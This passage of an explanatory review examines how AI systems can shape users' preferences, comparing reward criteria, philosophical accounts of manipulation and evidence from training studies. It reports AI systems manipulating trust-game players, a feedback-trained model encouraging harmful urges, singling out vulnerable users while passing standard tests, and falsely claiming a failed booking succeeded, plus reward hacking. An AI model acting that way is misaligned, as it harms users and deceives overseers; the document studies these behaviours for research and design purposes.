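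Adding up rewards across tastes also assumes that a point of reward means the same to each of a person's successive selves. Suppose we divide all the numbers in the illustration by four once her taste has moved from 0.2. Every later self still prefers A to B as before, but always-A now totals about 3.0, less than always-B's 4.0. We can't tell from her choices between A and B which scale is right. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons between a person's selves, as they do comparisons between people.

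Final reward is the most permissive towards influence. It scores every step by the final taste, including the steps that produced that taste, so the AI would convert Bob even if it had only one step. In the illustration, A totals 14.6 when scored by the taste it leaves behind (0.975), and her initial taste is not counted. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and the model learns to produce the ones they favour. An answer that flatters the judge or hides its faults can do well under that method.

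Judging everything by a person's initial preferences can entrench whatever they happened to want first, even though it seems to remove the AI's motive for influence. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the AI would keep him one, and would pull him back if he changed his mind. An AI using this criterion can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though poetry won't make him happy. The initial-reward AI urges him to become one, and he then hates it, rating each further step at −10. The AI keeps urging him on because it still judges each step by the ambition he no longer has.

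Carroll and colleagues also sketch how both problems could arise in *Overcooked*, the kitchen game from the earlier experiments on influence. A player enjoys either placing onions or delivering plates of soup, and doing one of these jobs moves her taste halfway towards it. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a player who likes placing onions has more to enjoy. If the player starts by liking only plates, a robot that maximises real-time reward would block the plates until she took up onions. A robot that maximises initial reward would keep her from handling onions, in case she came to like it. Nobody has reported running this thought experiment with people.

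The next three criteria try to keep the AI's influence out of the calculation. Natural shifts reward lets a person's standards develop, but only as they would have without the AI, and it still pushes Derek into poetry. A pupil who would never have taken to chess on her own gives a chess tutor no credit for the love of chess it might have taught her. Constrained real-time reward goes further and rules out any policy that alters the course of her preferences. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, that leaves doing nothing as the only optimal policy. Myopic reward ignores the future, which keeps the AI at B in the illustration, but only because the initial taste happens to lie just below 0.25. At 0.3 the same AI would show A from the first period and carry her taste upwards without having planned to. Short horizons can also hide harm, as when a recommender picks clickbait for the immediate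 click and the user stops trusting it. (How well short horizons work as a remedy is a matter for the section on limits.)

Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right taste, and the whole problem is how to pick it.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability", which requires that every reward function the person could come to have rates the policy at least as highly as inaction:

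$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_w(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_w(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for all } w \in W.$$

Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it couldn't improve for one self without making another worse off. This gives every possible self a veto. In the illustration, each showing of A loses 0.2 by the initial taste, so the initial self vetoes A and the AI shows only B. Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings inaction will be the only policy that passes.

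The result also depends on what counts as inaction. If the person would otherwise have seen nothing, which is worth 0, then both items are better than inaction by each of her tastes, so any mixture of A and B passes. No mixture is better than another for all her selves, so ParetoUD doesn't choose between them. A real company would have to decide whether "without the system" means a blank page, a chronological list, or a competitor's app.

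Another example shows why a ninth formula is unlikely to do better. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same numbers as Bob. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to converting Bob, yet a rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two alike. The model leaves out whatever separates the two cases, such as how the AI brought about the change.

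### Limits on how far preferences may move

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend the DR-MDP. They consider ParetoUD too conservative to be useful, and regard some influence on preferences as unavoidable and often good. Their model separates things that Carroll and colleagues lump together:

$$(x_{t+1}, w_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x_t, w_t, b_t, a_t, m_t).$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world, $w$ the person's preferences and $b$ her beliefs. The AI chooses the action $a$, while its designers set $m$, how the system presents information and frames options. Preferences come in layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and the layers can conflict.

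Kanwal and Tran restrict the policies a designer may use, rather than choosing one set of preferences as the standard. One restriction is that the system must not, on average, increase a person's errors about facts that her preferences depend on. Another caps the distance between her expected preferences and those expected under a baseline policy, both at each moment and summed over time.

In the illustration, with always-B as the baseline, a cap of 1 on the sum rules out always-A, whose sum is 3.2. The best remaining policy for real-time reward shows B three times and then A twice. It earns 4.8, and her taste ends at 0.8. The cap therefore reduces the influence but doesn't end it. It also favours late influence, because a change made early counts again in every later period. A system that ran for longer than the period covered by the designer's calculation could leave the person with a new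 taste that had added little to the sum.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap on single moments to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline. The first showing of A moves her taste by 0.4 and the second by only 0.2. A cap of 0.4 would allow the first change but forbid the second, slower one, because it takes her 0.6 from the baseline. To limit speed, a designer would have to compare each period with the one before.

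They also require that the person not strongly regret what happened, judging by her final preferences. In the illustration, always-A easily meets this requirement for the same reason that it wins under final reward, so the requirement protects her only in combination with the others.

The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an AI tutor, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the pupil with one who has a human tutor, which would allow the pupil to learn to love chess. They also point out that a baseline of minimal intervention works poorly when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Their framework is a sketch without experiments, and it leaves others to specify the distances, the caps and the baseline. It also requires the AI to track preferences and beliefs that nobody can observe directly.

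### Whether behaviour can reveal a changed preference

Every criterion except a fixed, hand-picked taste requires finding out what the person wants, and usually how that has changed. Economists and computer scientists have worked for decades on inferring wants from choices, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this work in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The standard model in both fields, which LOQA also uses for its learner, makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its value. Rawat and Rust describe the central obstacle in both fields as the identification problem, that more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour.

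The two items can show how serious this is. Suppose three women now choose between A and B for themselves, and each chooses A 45% of the time. After an AI has shown them A for a while, each chooses it 80% of the time.

| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste | Taste 0.2, so A is worth 0.6 and B 0.8 | Taste 0.6, so A is worth 1.8 and B 0.4 |
| Her belief | Taste 0.6, but she gives A only one chance in nine of being any good | Taste 0.6, and she knows that A is good |
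| Her policy | Taste 0.6, but from habit she picks A 45% of the time | Taste 0.6, and trial and error has brought her to 80% |

In the second case, A's expected value before the change is one-ninth of 1.8, or 0.2, which is 0.2 less than B's. The gap is the same as in the first case, so the formula again gives 45%. The third woman is a gradient learner who hasn't finished learning. An observer with a perfect record of all three women's choices could not tell them apart.

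Each showing of A left the first woman 0.2 worse off, judged by her initial taste. The other two had preferred A all along. It was worth 1.4 more to them than B, so showing it benefited them. An AI that maximised initial reward should therefore have shown B to the first woman and A to the others.

The same ambiguity arises in transport research. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that a person's inferred preference for staying at home may reflect childcare duties or a lack of transport she can use. If an AI system found her a childminder, she would start going out, and a model fitted to her movements could show a change in preference even if her preferences had stayed the same.

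Fitting a DR-MDP to clicks might give a changed reward parameter for all three women. Carroll and colleagues define the parameter as the person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because existing methods for learning rewards from feedback pick up all of these together. They would prefer not to count a change of belief as a change of reward, but they expect that separating the two will be very hard. Writing beliefs as a separate variable, as Kanwal and Tran do, is not enough, because that model could also fit the three women's clicks in several ways.

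More records of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even someone who chooses exactly by the standard formula, with a known discount factor and in a world whose workings we know, reveals her rewards only up to a "state-dependent potential". This means that we can attach any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and replace her reward $r$ with

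$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s, a] - \Phi(s)$$

without changing anything she does. For example, let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and attach 10 to being in a café and 0 to being at home. She now gets 9 extra points whenever she chooses to be in the café next, and loses 10 whenever she is there. The two cancel out over time, so she visits the café exactly as often as before. But the two reward functions disagree by 10 points about how well off she is if she simply finds herself in the café. An AI system that moves people from one situation to another might thus make someone better off by one reward function and worse off by the other, and her later choices would fit both.

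An experimenter would have to intervene to tell the three women apart, so a company's usual logs would not be enough. The experimenter could let each woman try A thoroughly before the AI had shown it to anyone. The second woman would jump to 80% at once, and the first would stay at 45%, provided that the trial didn't itself give her a taste for A. The experimenter could separate belief from habit by announcing that A and B had swapped places. Someone who acts on beliefs would switch immediately, while someone who learns only by trial and error would need many more choices to do so.

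Asking people what they want is another option, but the question can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research on this, including the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. A weekly survey asking the first woman about A might have some of the same effect as showing it to her.

The third woman raises a separate problem, because most methods for inferring rewards assume that the person already acts almost optimally. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and ask what an observer can infer about someone who is still learning to get what she wants. They consider no-regret learners, and learners whose choices come to follow the standard formula over time. Some methods have guarantees in these settings, and they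 prove that others cannot have any. Their learner pursues the same underlying reward function throughout. If an AI system is changing her taste while she learns, the observer also has to infer how her reward function is changing.

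## Deciding whether a case of shaping is manipulation

We might object to Bob's recommender but not to Diana's trainer on the grounds that only the recommender was manipulative. To defend that judgement, we need an account of manipulation that depends on how a system changed someone as well as what she wanted before and after.

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of manipulation and haven't agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) treats which influences are manipulative and when manipulation is wrong as separate questions. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb, for example, may be doing the right thing. A shaper could likewise be justified in manipulating someone, and it could also harm someone without manipulating them.

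### Reason, awareness and mistakes

Manipulation is often described as influence that bypasses a person's reason. Read literally, this definition covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising (if they worked as people imagine) but leaves out guilt trips, which people do think about. If the definition is loosened to include any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, it becomes too broad, because it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a smart suit to a job interview.

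Most shapers don't literally bypass the learner's reason. A LOLA agent relies on the learner to find out which actions earn more reward and then take them. Adversarial Cheap Talk comes closest to bypassing reason, since its messages give the learner no reason to do anything.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a version that fits shaping better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a manipulator uses a person's ability to respond to reasons and intentionally interferes with it so that she responds badly. MAX, the trust-game agent that built up trust and then kept the money, seems to do this, because its strategy worked only if people drew a sensible conclusion from its early repayments. But whether they responded badly depends on what counts as a reason. A person who invested in the last round may have responded well to the evidence she had, even though, given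 what MAX was about to do, she should have kept her money.

A second account, which focuses on awareness, comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019). *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. To apply this to a shaper, we would ask what its users know or could easily find out, and whether its training rewards finding their weaknesses. Dezfouli's agent in the two-squares task did well because people couldn't see what the other square would have paid, so it fits this account closely.

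The usual objection is that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are manipulative even though everyone can see them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests in reply that someone who knows about an influence and assents to it is persuaded, while someone who knows about it and doesn't assent is coerced. But a man who gives in to a nagging app that he could easily delete hasn't really assented, and nobody has forced him.

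Radim Belohrad offers a different defence, in which the manipulator hides her intentions but the influence itself can be visible. This fits MAX, whose repayments were visible while its plan to stop repaying was not. It doesn't fit a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parents know what the teenager wants.

In 1996, Robert Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. A false belief falls short, as does an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. We would therefore look for faults in a person's beliefs, desires or emotions that raise the shaper's reward. The hostile trivia assistant, for example, gained from misplaced trust.

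Noggle's definition depends on whose ideals count. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* describes his standard as the norms that the influencer endorses, so someone who sincerely passes on a false belief is not a manipulator. But a trained network presumably endorses no norms about what its users should believe, so either no AI shaper would count as a manipulator or we would have to use the designer's norms. Other philosophers use an objective standard. This works better for beliefs than for tastes, because there is a fact about whether MAX will repay but no similar fact about how much a person should like item A.

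None of these accounts deals easily with open pressure. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms. The book classes this as manipulation, between persuasion and coercion. An Advantage Alignment system that treated a user worse after she cancelled a subscription could put her under similar pressure without giving her any false belief. Noggle's later Mistake Account (2025) covers such cases by treating giving in as the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement. But giving in may sometimes be the sensible choice, so it is unclear whether the account covers all pressure.

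### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by AI systems along four dimensions and explain why each is hard to measure. They don't propose a single definition of manipulation.

A system has an incentive to influence a person if influencing them increases its reward in training. One way to check is to draw a causal influence diagram, with arrows from the system's decision to whatever it affects, and from there to its reward. If a path runs from the decision to the reward through the person's beliefs or behaviour, the system has an incentive to influence them. LOLA's shaping term contains such a path. The factor $\nabla_{\theta_a}\nabla_{\theta_h} V_h$ represents the arrow from the shaper to the learner's update, and $\nabla_{\theta_h} V_a$ represents the arrow from the learner to the shaper's return.

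But systems don't always act on an incentive to manipulate, and they can behave manipulatively without one. A language model might copy manipulative writing from its training data, so an auditor would need to examine the data as well as the objective.

Intent is meant to separate systematic influence from accidents, such as a harmful action that a system tries once while exploring. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean to suggest that the system has a mind or to absolve its designers of responsibility. One test they discuss, by Henry Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it.

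LOLA foresees the learner's next update in the sense that it calculates it. What SHAPER foresees is harder to determine, because it learns by trial and error and has no explicit prediction to inspect. A behavioural test may work better for SHAPER, in which we change how the learner responds and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence. Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a learner that stopped updating partway through, and SHAPER responded to the change by switching tactics to exploit it.

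Intent is hardest to judge when a company tries several versions of its app and keeps the one that earns the most. None of the versions plans anything, and the company may not know why that one earned more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar algorithm and considers, among other options, Michael Klenk's view that manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether its method gives people good reasons for what they do. On this view, the company could be manipulating its users if it adopts the highest-earning version without asking why it earned more.

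Laws also differ on whether manipulation must be intentional. According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), the Act's ban covers manipulative techniques used "purposefully". Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but need not be in the United Kingdom.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask people about this, but they may misunderstand the system, or agree that it influenced them because the question suggests it did. It is also unclear what people would need to know for the influence not to count as covert. They might be unaware that a program is involved, or know about the program but not what its training rewards. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* considers covertness a good proxy for manipulation overall but warns that relying on it can backfire.

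Judging whether someone was harmed requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In a made-up example, a person playing against MAX gets 20 units each round. In each of the first eight rounds, she invests 10 and gets back half of the tripled money, so she earns 25 a round. In the last two rounds, she invests all 20 and gets nothing back. Her total is 200, the same as if she had never invested, but 60 less than if her partner had repaid half every time.

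### Six cases

The table applies these ideas to six cases. It assumes that people don't know what the agents' training rewarded, but that the pupil knows her teacher is trying to teach her.

| Case | Does it subvert reason? | Is the influence hidden? | Does it induce a faulty mental state? | Incentive, intent, covertness and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat between equals | No. It gives the other player a reason to cooperate. | No. The pattern is easy to see. | No. Cooperation really does pay. | Incentive and intent if training produced it; little covertness; both gain |
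| Teacher who sequences lessons | No, if the lessons build understanding | The aim is open, though the reasons for the order may not be. | No, unless a lesson leaves a false belief | Incentive and intent; little covertness; usually a benefit |
| FAIR | Possibly. Its early generosity was partly a tactic. | Yes | Only if people expected the generosity to last | Incentive, intent and covertness; probably no harm |
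| MAX | Yes, if reasons include what the partner will do | Yes | Yes. People expect repayments that won't come. | Incentive, intent and covertness; harm compared with a fair partner |
| Language-model shaper that exploits a learner | Only if following rewards counts as responding to reasons | It is unclear what the learner could be aware of. | Only if a policy can contain a mistaken belief | Incentive and probably intent; covertness unclear; the learner earns less than by defecting |
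| Recommender that changes taste | Unclear. Repeated exposure is not a reason, but many ordinary tastes begin that way. | Yes, if users think it only reflects their tastes | Only if there is a standard for tastes | Incentive if it plans ahead; intent varies; often covert; harm depends on which taste is the judge |

MAX is the clearest case of manipulation, and the accounts disagree more about FAIR. FAIR's plan was as hidden as MAX's, so if hidden influence is enough, both manipulated people. If manipulation requires harm, FAIR probably didn't manipulate anyone. On Noggle's account, the answer depends on whether people expected FAIR to be more generous than it was, and Dezfouli and colleagues don't report what people expected. If FAIR was manipulative, the equal earnings might justify what it did, but it would still be manipulation.

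Tit-for-tat passes every test in the table but looks more manipulative if pressure counts as manipulation, because the player punishes defection until the other player cooperates. Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the earliest philosophical analyses of manipulation, counted pressure as manipulative only if it targets a supposed weakness. Tit-for-tat doesn't depend on a weakness, since it works on anyone who would rather cooperate than be punished.

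The language-model case is hard to classify as manipulation mainly because of the learner. Garcia Segura and colleagues conclude that language models can shape and be shaped through interaction alone, and their learner lost heavily by any reasonable comparison. But accounts of manipulation are about people, who have reasons, beliefs and some awareness of what others are doing to them. The experiment is good evidence that a system can learn an exploitative strategy, but weaker evidence that the learner was something that can be manipulated.

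An older account of manipulation, by the political theorist Alan Ware, fits the recommender best. According to *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021), Ware explicitly included changes to a person's tastes and values, provided that she doesn't know or understand how the influence affects her choices. He also required that a moral agent in the manipulator's position would normally be responsible for the results. We can apply that condition without deciding what an algorithm intends, by asking whether we would hold a human editor responsible for doing the same thing.

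Some philosophers doubt that any definition will fit every case. Shlomo Cohen thinks that influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to different degrees, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is objectionable. This is probably the best way for someone designing a shaper to use the table, because hidden aims, false beliefs and losses to the user require different changes, whether or not everyone agrees to call the system manipulative.

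### Whether all shaping is manipulation, or none

Intentionally influencing how someone learns does not seem enough to count as manipulation, though some researchers treat all intentional influence on people as manipulation, whether or not it harms them. By their standard, every shaper manipulates, because it chooses its actions partly for their effect on someone's learning. A tutoring system that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn would also be manipulative, yet Carroll and colleagues point out that it would be useless if it didn't influence them. Open incentives also work through learning. In the original bonus example, both sides gained, and if the company had published its rule for setting the bonus, the person would probably have had no grounds to call it manipulation.

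A good reply to this is that LOLA can behave the same way whether the person gains or loses, as the version with annoying notifications showed. The philosopher Claudia Mills says that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and this describes LOLA rather well. On Klenk's view, the problem is that the system's behavior doesn't depend on whether it gives the person good reasons, even when it happens to.

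The reply shows that indifference to the learner is built into standard shaping objectives. But a designer can put the learner's interests into the objective, as FAIR does to some extent by rewarding equal earnings. The reply would also count a shopkeeper as manipulative for putting up a truthful discount sign without caring why customers come in, even though the sign gives them a real reason that they can see and weigh. Indifference makes manipulation more likely, because nothing stops the shaper from using bad reasons when they work better, but an indifferent shaper can still give a good reason without manipulating anyone.

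Standard shaping can be manipulation even though the learner's rewards never change. Most accounts of manipulation include false beliefs, so a change in preferences isn't necessary. MAX, for example, exploited people by changing what they expected, while they presumably wanted money throughout.

A defender might reply that a shaper changes only the learner's situation, by making some actions more rewarding and others less. Noggle uses a case from Rudinow to show why this matters. A man wants a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night, but the admitting officer refuses. He climbs a water tower, and the police, who think he is suicidal, bring him back and ask the clinic to take him. The admitting officer isn't fooled but now has little choice. The man changed the police's beliefs and the admitting officer's situation, and some philosophers would call only the first change manipulation.

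The distinction explains much of the difference between tit-for-tat and MAX. Tit-for-tat changes what cooperation is worth, and the other player learns what it is really worth. MAX made investing look better than it turned out to be, which is closer to what the man did to the police. But shaping that works through payoffs can still be manipulative. A friend who threatens to end the friendship unless he gets his way also changes the situation, and most people would call that emotional blackmail.

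A better reply is that MAX told no lies and was playing a game. People accept bluffing in poker and misdirection in sport, and every repayment that MAX made was real. However, true information can mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by mentioning real recent crashes. Agreeing to a game's rules may make manipulation acceptable, but it may still be manipulation. Poker players also know that their opponents will bluff, whereas a person who asks an AI assistant for advice hasn't agreed to anything similar.

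### Shaping strength as a measure of manipulation

One could try to measure manipulation using the formulas for opponent shaping. In Advantage Alignment, a designer can adjust $\beta$, which sets how much weight the shaper gives to its influence on the learner. The shaper also estimates the learner's advantages, and an experimenter can check how accurate those estimates are. By this measure, a system would be more manipulative the larger its $\beta$ and the more accurate its model of the person.

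Both quantities bear on a shaper's incentive and ability to influence a learner. An experimenter could raise one, keep everything else the same, and see whether the learner ends up better or worse off. But the quantities themselves don't measure harm, concealment or consent.

In the bonus example, the shaping term and the accuracy of the app's model were the same with and without the notifications, but only one version left the person worse off. Dezfouli and colleagues likewise trained MAX and FAIR on the same simulated people, so a better model of people can't explain why MAX was worse for them.

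Concealment doesn't appear in the formula either. If the company published its rule for setting bonuses, the influence would no longer be hidden, but $\beta$ would stay the same. A pupil who asked her tutor to plan further ahead for her would in effect be consenting to more weight on influence.

Even as a measure of influence, $\beta$ is hard to compare between systems, because it multiplies the learner's advantage in the formula for the modified advantage. Measuring the learner's rewards in pence instead of pounds would make those advantages 100 times as large, so a $\beta$ one hundredth as large would give exactly the same behaviour.

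A low score could also be misleading. RaCaS, which used no fitted model of how people learn, steered them about as strongly as Dezfouli's trained agent. A chatbot that had learned manipulative behavior from its training data might have no shaping term.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead measures how far a conversation changes a user's beliefs. A change shows that the system had an effect, but not that it manipulated the user, since an honest geography lesson also changes beliefs. The study's definition of manipulation excludes such lessons by requiring an objective hidden from the user. To classify a shaper in the same way, we would need to know its objective and what the user knew about it, as well as how much it influenced her.

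### Consent and later approval

In some cases, shaping isn't manipulation because the person consented to it. Someone might ask a recommender to get her more interested in mathematics, and Carroll and colleagues think people can meaningfully consent to this kind of influence. If Diana asks her trainer on Monday to nag her on Friday, the nagging isn't hidden, and it serves her own plan.

But consent covers only what a person understood when she gave it. A pupil doesn't need to know why her tutor teaches fractions before ratios, as long as she knows that the tutor is trying to teach her mathematics. Someone who agrees to "personalised content" may not know that the system will try to change her tastes so that she is easier to please. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation can invalidate consent, so a system can't justify its influence by steering people into agreeing to it.

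Another option is to ask users directly. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. They acknowledge that companies have a conflict of interest when users want to spend less time there, and that it may be wrong to respect some of the preferences people express.

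A person's later approval of an influence is hard to interpret when it rests on a preference that the influence produced. The woman who came to like item A was glad that the AI had shown it to her, and Bob, once converted, would be glad too. The more completely a system changes what people want, the more likely they are to approve, so approval alone can't show that the change was acceptable.

Ignoring all approval of this kind would also be a mistake. The pupil who came to love chess approves of her lessons because of a taste her tutor helped create. Relying on her earlier preferences wouldn't solve the problem either, because other people and systems shaped those too. A woman's initial taste of 0.2 for item A might have come from last year's recommender.

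One way to test approval is to tell people how the influence worked. The pupil would probably still be glad if she learned how her tutor had chosen the lessons. Bob might feel differently if he learned that the recommender had shown him conspiracy theories because believers click more. If he still approved, that would be weak evidence in the recommender's favour, because the recommender had shaped the beliefs he used to judge it. An objection would be stronger evidence against it, because he would be objecting despite changes that favoured approval.

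Approval may also justify manipulation without changing the fact that it was manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into staying away. She may later thank him, and he may have done the right thing, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation if he could.

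Users' approval is least informative when the system has trained on it. If a company rewarded its shaper whenever users said they were glad of how they had changed, training would favor any method that got them to say so. Carroll and colleagues discuss a related problem, feedback tampering, in which a system manipulates users into giving feedback that raises its reward without making them better off. A survey that isn't used to train the system or choose which version to keep would be more trustworthy, though the people answering it would still have the tastes the system gave them.

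## Limiting and detecting the shaping of users

A developer may want to limit how a system shapes its users, and an auditor may want to detect that shaping, even if nobody has settled whether it is manipulation. Both need to know what causes the shaping, because a remedy for one cause may not affect another.

### Three routes to shaping

A designer can write a shaping term into the objective, as in LOLA and Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also lead to shaping if it adds up reward over a period in which users adapt. MAX, the trust-game agent, learned to steer people this way. Finally, selection can lead to shaping, because a company that keeps whichever version has the best long-run figures may keep the one that taught users the most profitable habits.

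| | Explicit shaping term | Reward summed while users adapt | Selection among versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single-turn feedback training** | No | No, because each reply earns its reward at once | Only if developers choose between the trained models by what users do later |
| **Multi-session training** | Only if a designer adds one | Yes | Possible as well |
| **Deployment tests** | No | Not from the test itself | Yes, if the test lasts long enough for users to adapt |

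Selection can bring back an incentive that training was meant to remove. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. They set the discount factor to zero, so each agent trained only on its present reward and should have learned to defect, as almost all of them did with plain gradient training.

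They then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate, though no agent's own objective had changed. An agent that cooperated early on later received the benefit, so it scored well and was copied.

The same thing happened even when selection took place after every step. An agent that is likely to cooperate now probably cooperated a moment ago too, so its present score already includes the benefit of its past behaviour. This correlation also misled some Q-learners trained without selection. In three of five runs, Q-learners with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

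In a simulated news recommender, selecting systems for accuracy made users' interests drift faster and further, partly because the systems learned faster. But among recommenders with the same accuracy, selection was still associated with more drift once accuracy passed 60%. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real readers' interests change. It shows that a company can't rule out shaping just by checking that each version was trained on immediate clicks.

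### Language models trained on user feedback

A system can do well by exploiting a weakness that users already have, such as a liking for flattery. It shapes users only if its behaviour depends on how they will change. Most of the evidence from language models is about fixed weaknesses.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the simulated users told the model about a destructive urge, such as a wish to take drugs, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them. The model began encouraging them within a few rounds of training.

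When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from their character descriptions and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety training data improved the scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

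Filtering the training data had mixed results. In another setting, the model had to book a trip using a tool that always failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the model learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

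These conversations lasted one or two turns, and the simulated users learned nothing from one conversation to the next, so the model was exploiting fixed weaknesses. It came closest to shaping in a setting where users asked whether to try something harmful and rated the model partly by how they felt afterwards. The model learned to push them towards it and was rewarded for a reaction that came after its advice, but it still didn't have to anticipate how users would change as they learned. Trials with horizons of up to ten steps produced no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable, so they are weak evidence that longer horizons are safe.

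Several 2026 papers also keep the users or judges fixed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* explains sycophancy as a model exploiting a reward model that can't easily tell help from agreement. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) continuously updates a model on reactions from simulated users who are friendly and accept refusals. The simulator is a frozen language model, so any drift during training is in the assistant.

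*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) fits a simulator to people's engagement histories, freezes it and uses its predictions as rewards. Freezing the weights doesn't rule out shaping, because the simulator, like Dezfouli's network, takes a history as input. Its predictions could therefore change as a simulated user gains experience. A recommender could learn to exploit this if its reward covered a whole sequence of recommendations, but a reward for each item alone wouldn't encourage it to do so.

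*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training rewarded only the last reply in a fixed piece of conversation. But the team then tested each new version on randomly chosen users for seven days, measuring how regularly people used the characters and how much active users used them. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the one before. The largest gains were 8.8% in the first measure and 19.4% in the second.

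This method selects versions by what users do over a week, so it could favour a version that builds habits. The figures don't show that it did, because a more enjoyable version would also score higher. Plotting the improvement day by day could help distinguish the two, since a more enjoyable chatbot should have an advantage from the start, whereas a habit takes time to form.

Version 12, the failure in the series, was different because it exploited a weakness in the reward model. The reward model rated it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. The live test exposed the problem, as active users did 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted to the reward model, and they now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

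Training across sessions comes closest to shaping. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), most of whom are based at Slingshot AI, worked on the company's mental-health chatbot, Ash. They trained a model to predict what users would do after each reply, including whether they would return within a given number of days. They then trained the chatbot to prefer replies with a high predicted value. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share who came back rose by 2.15 percentage points after one day and 2.60 points after seven.

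Since this reward includes what people do days later, a reply that changed the user could earn more than one that only pleased her. But Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether the chatbot learned to change users, and people may have come back because they liked the conversations. Researchers could check by training one chatbot on simulated users who change between sessions and another on simulated users who don't, then comparing what the two learn to say. Khan and colleagues made a similar comparison using a frozen learner.

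### Shorter horizons

The simplest remedy is to stop rewarding a system for anything that happens after users have had time to adapt. This removes its incentive to change them for later reward, but also its incentive to teach them anything slowly. A tutor rewarded only for today's answers has no reason to give a hard lesson that won't help until next month.

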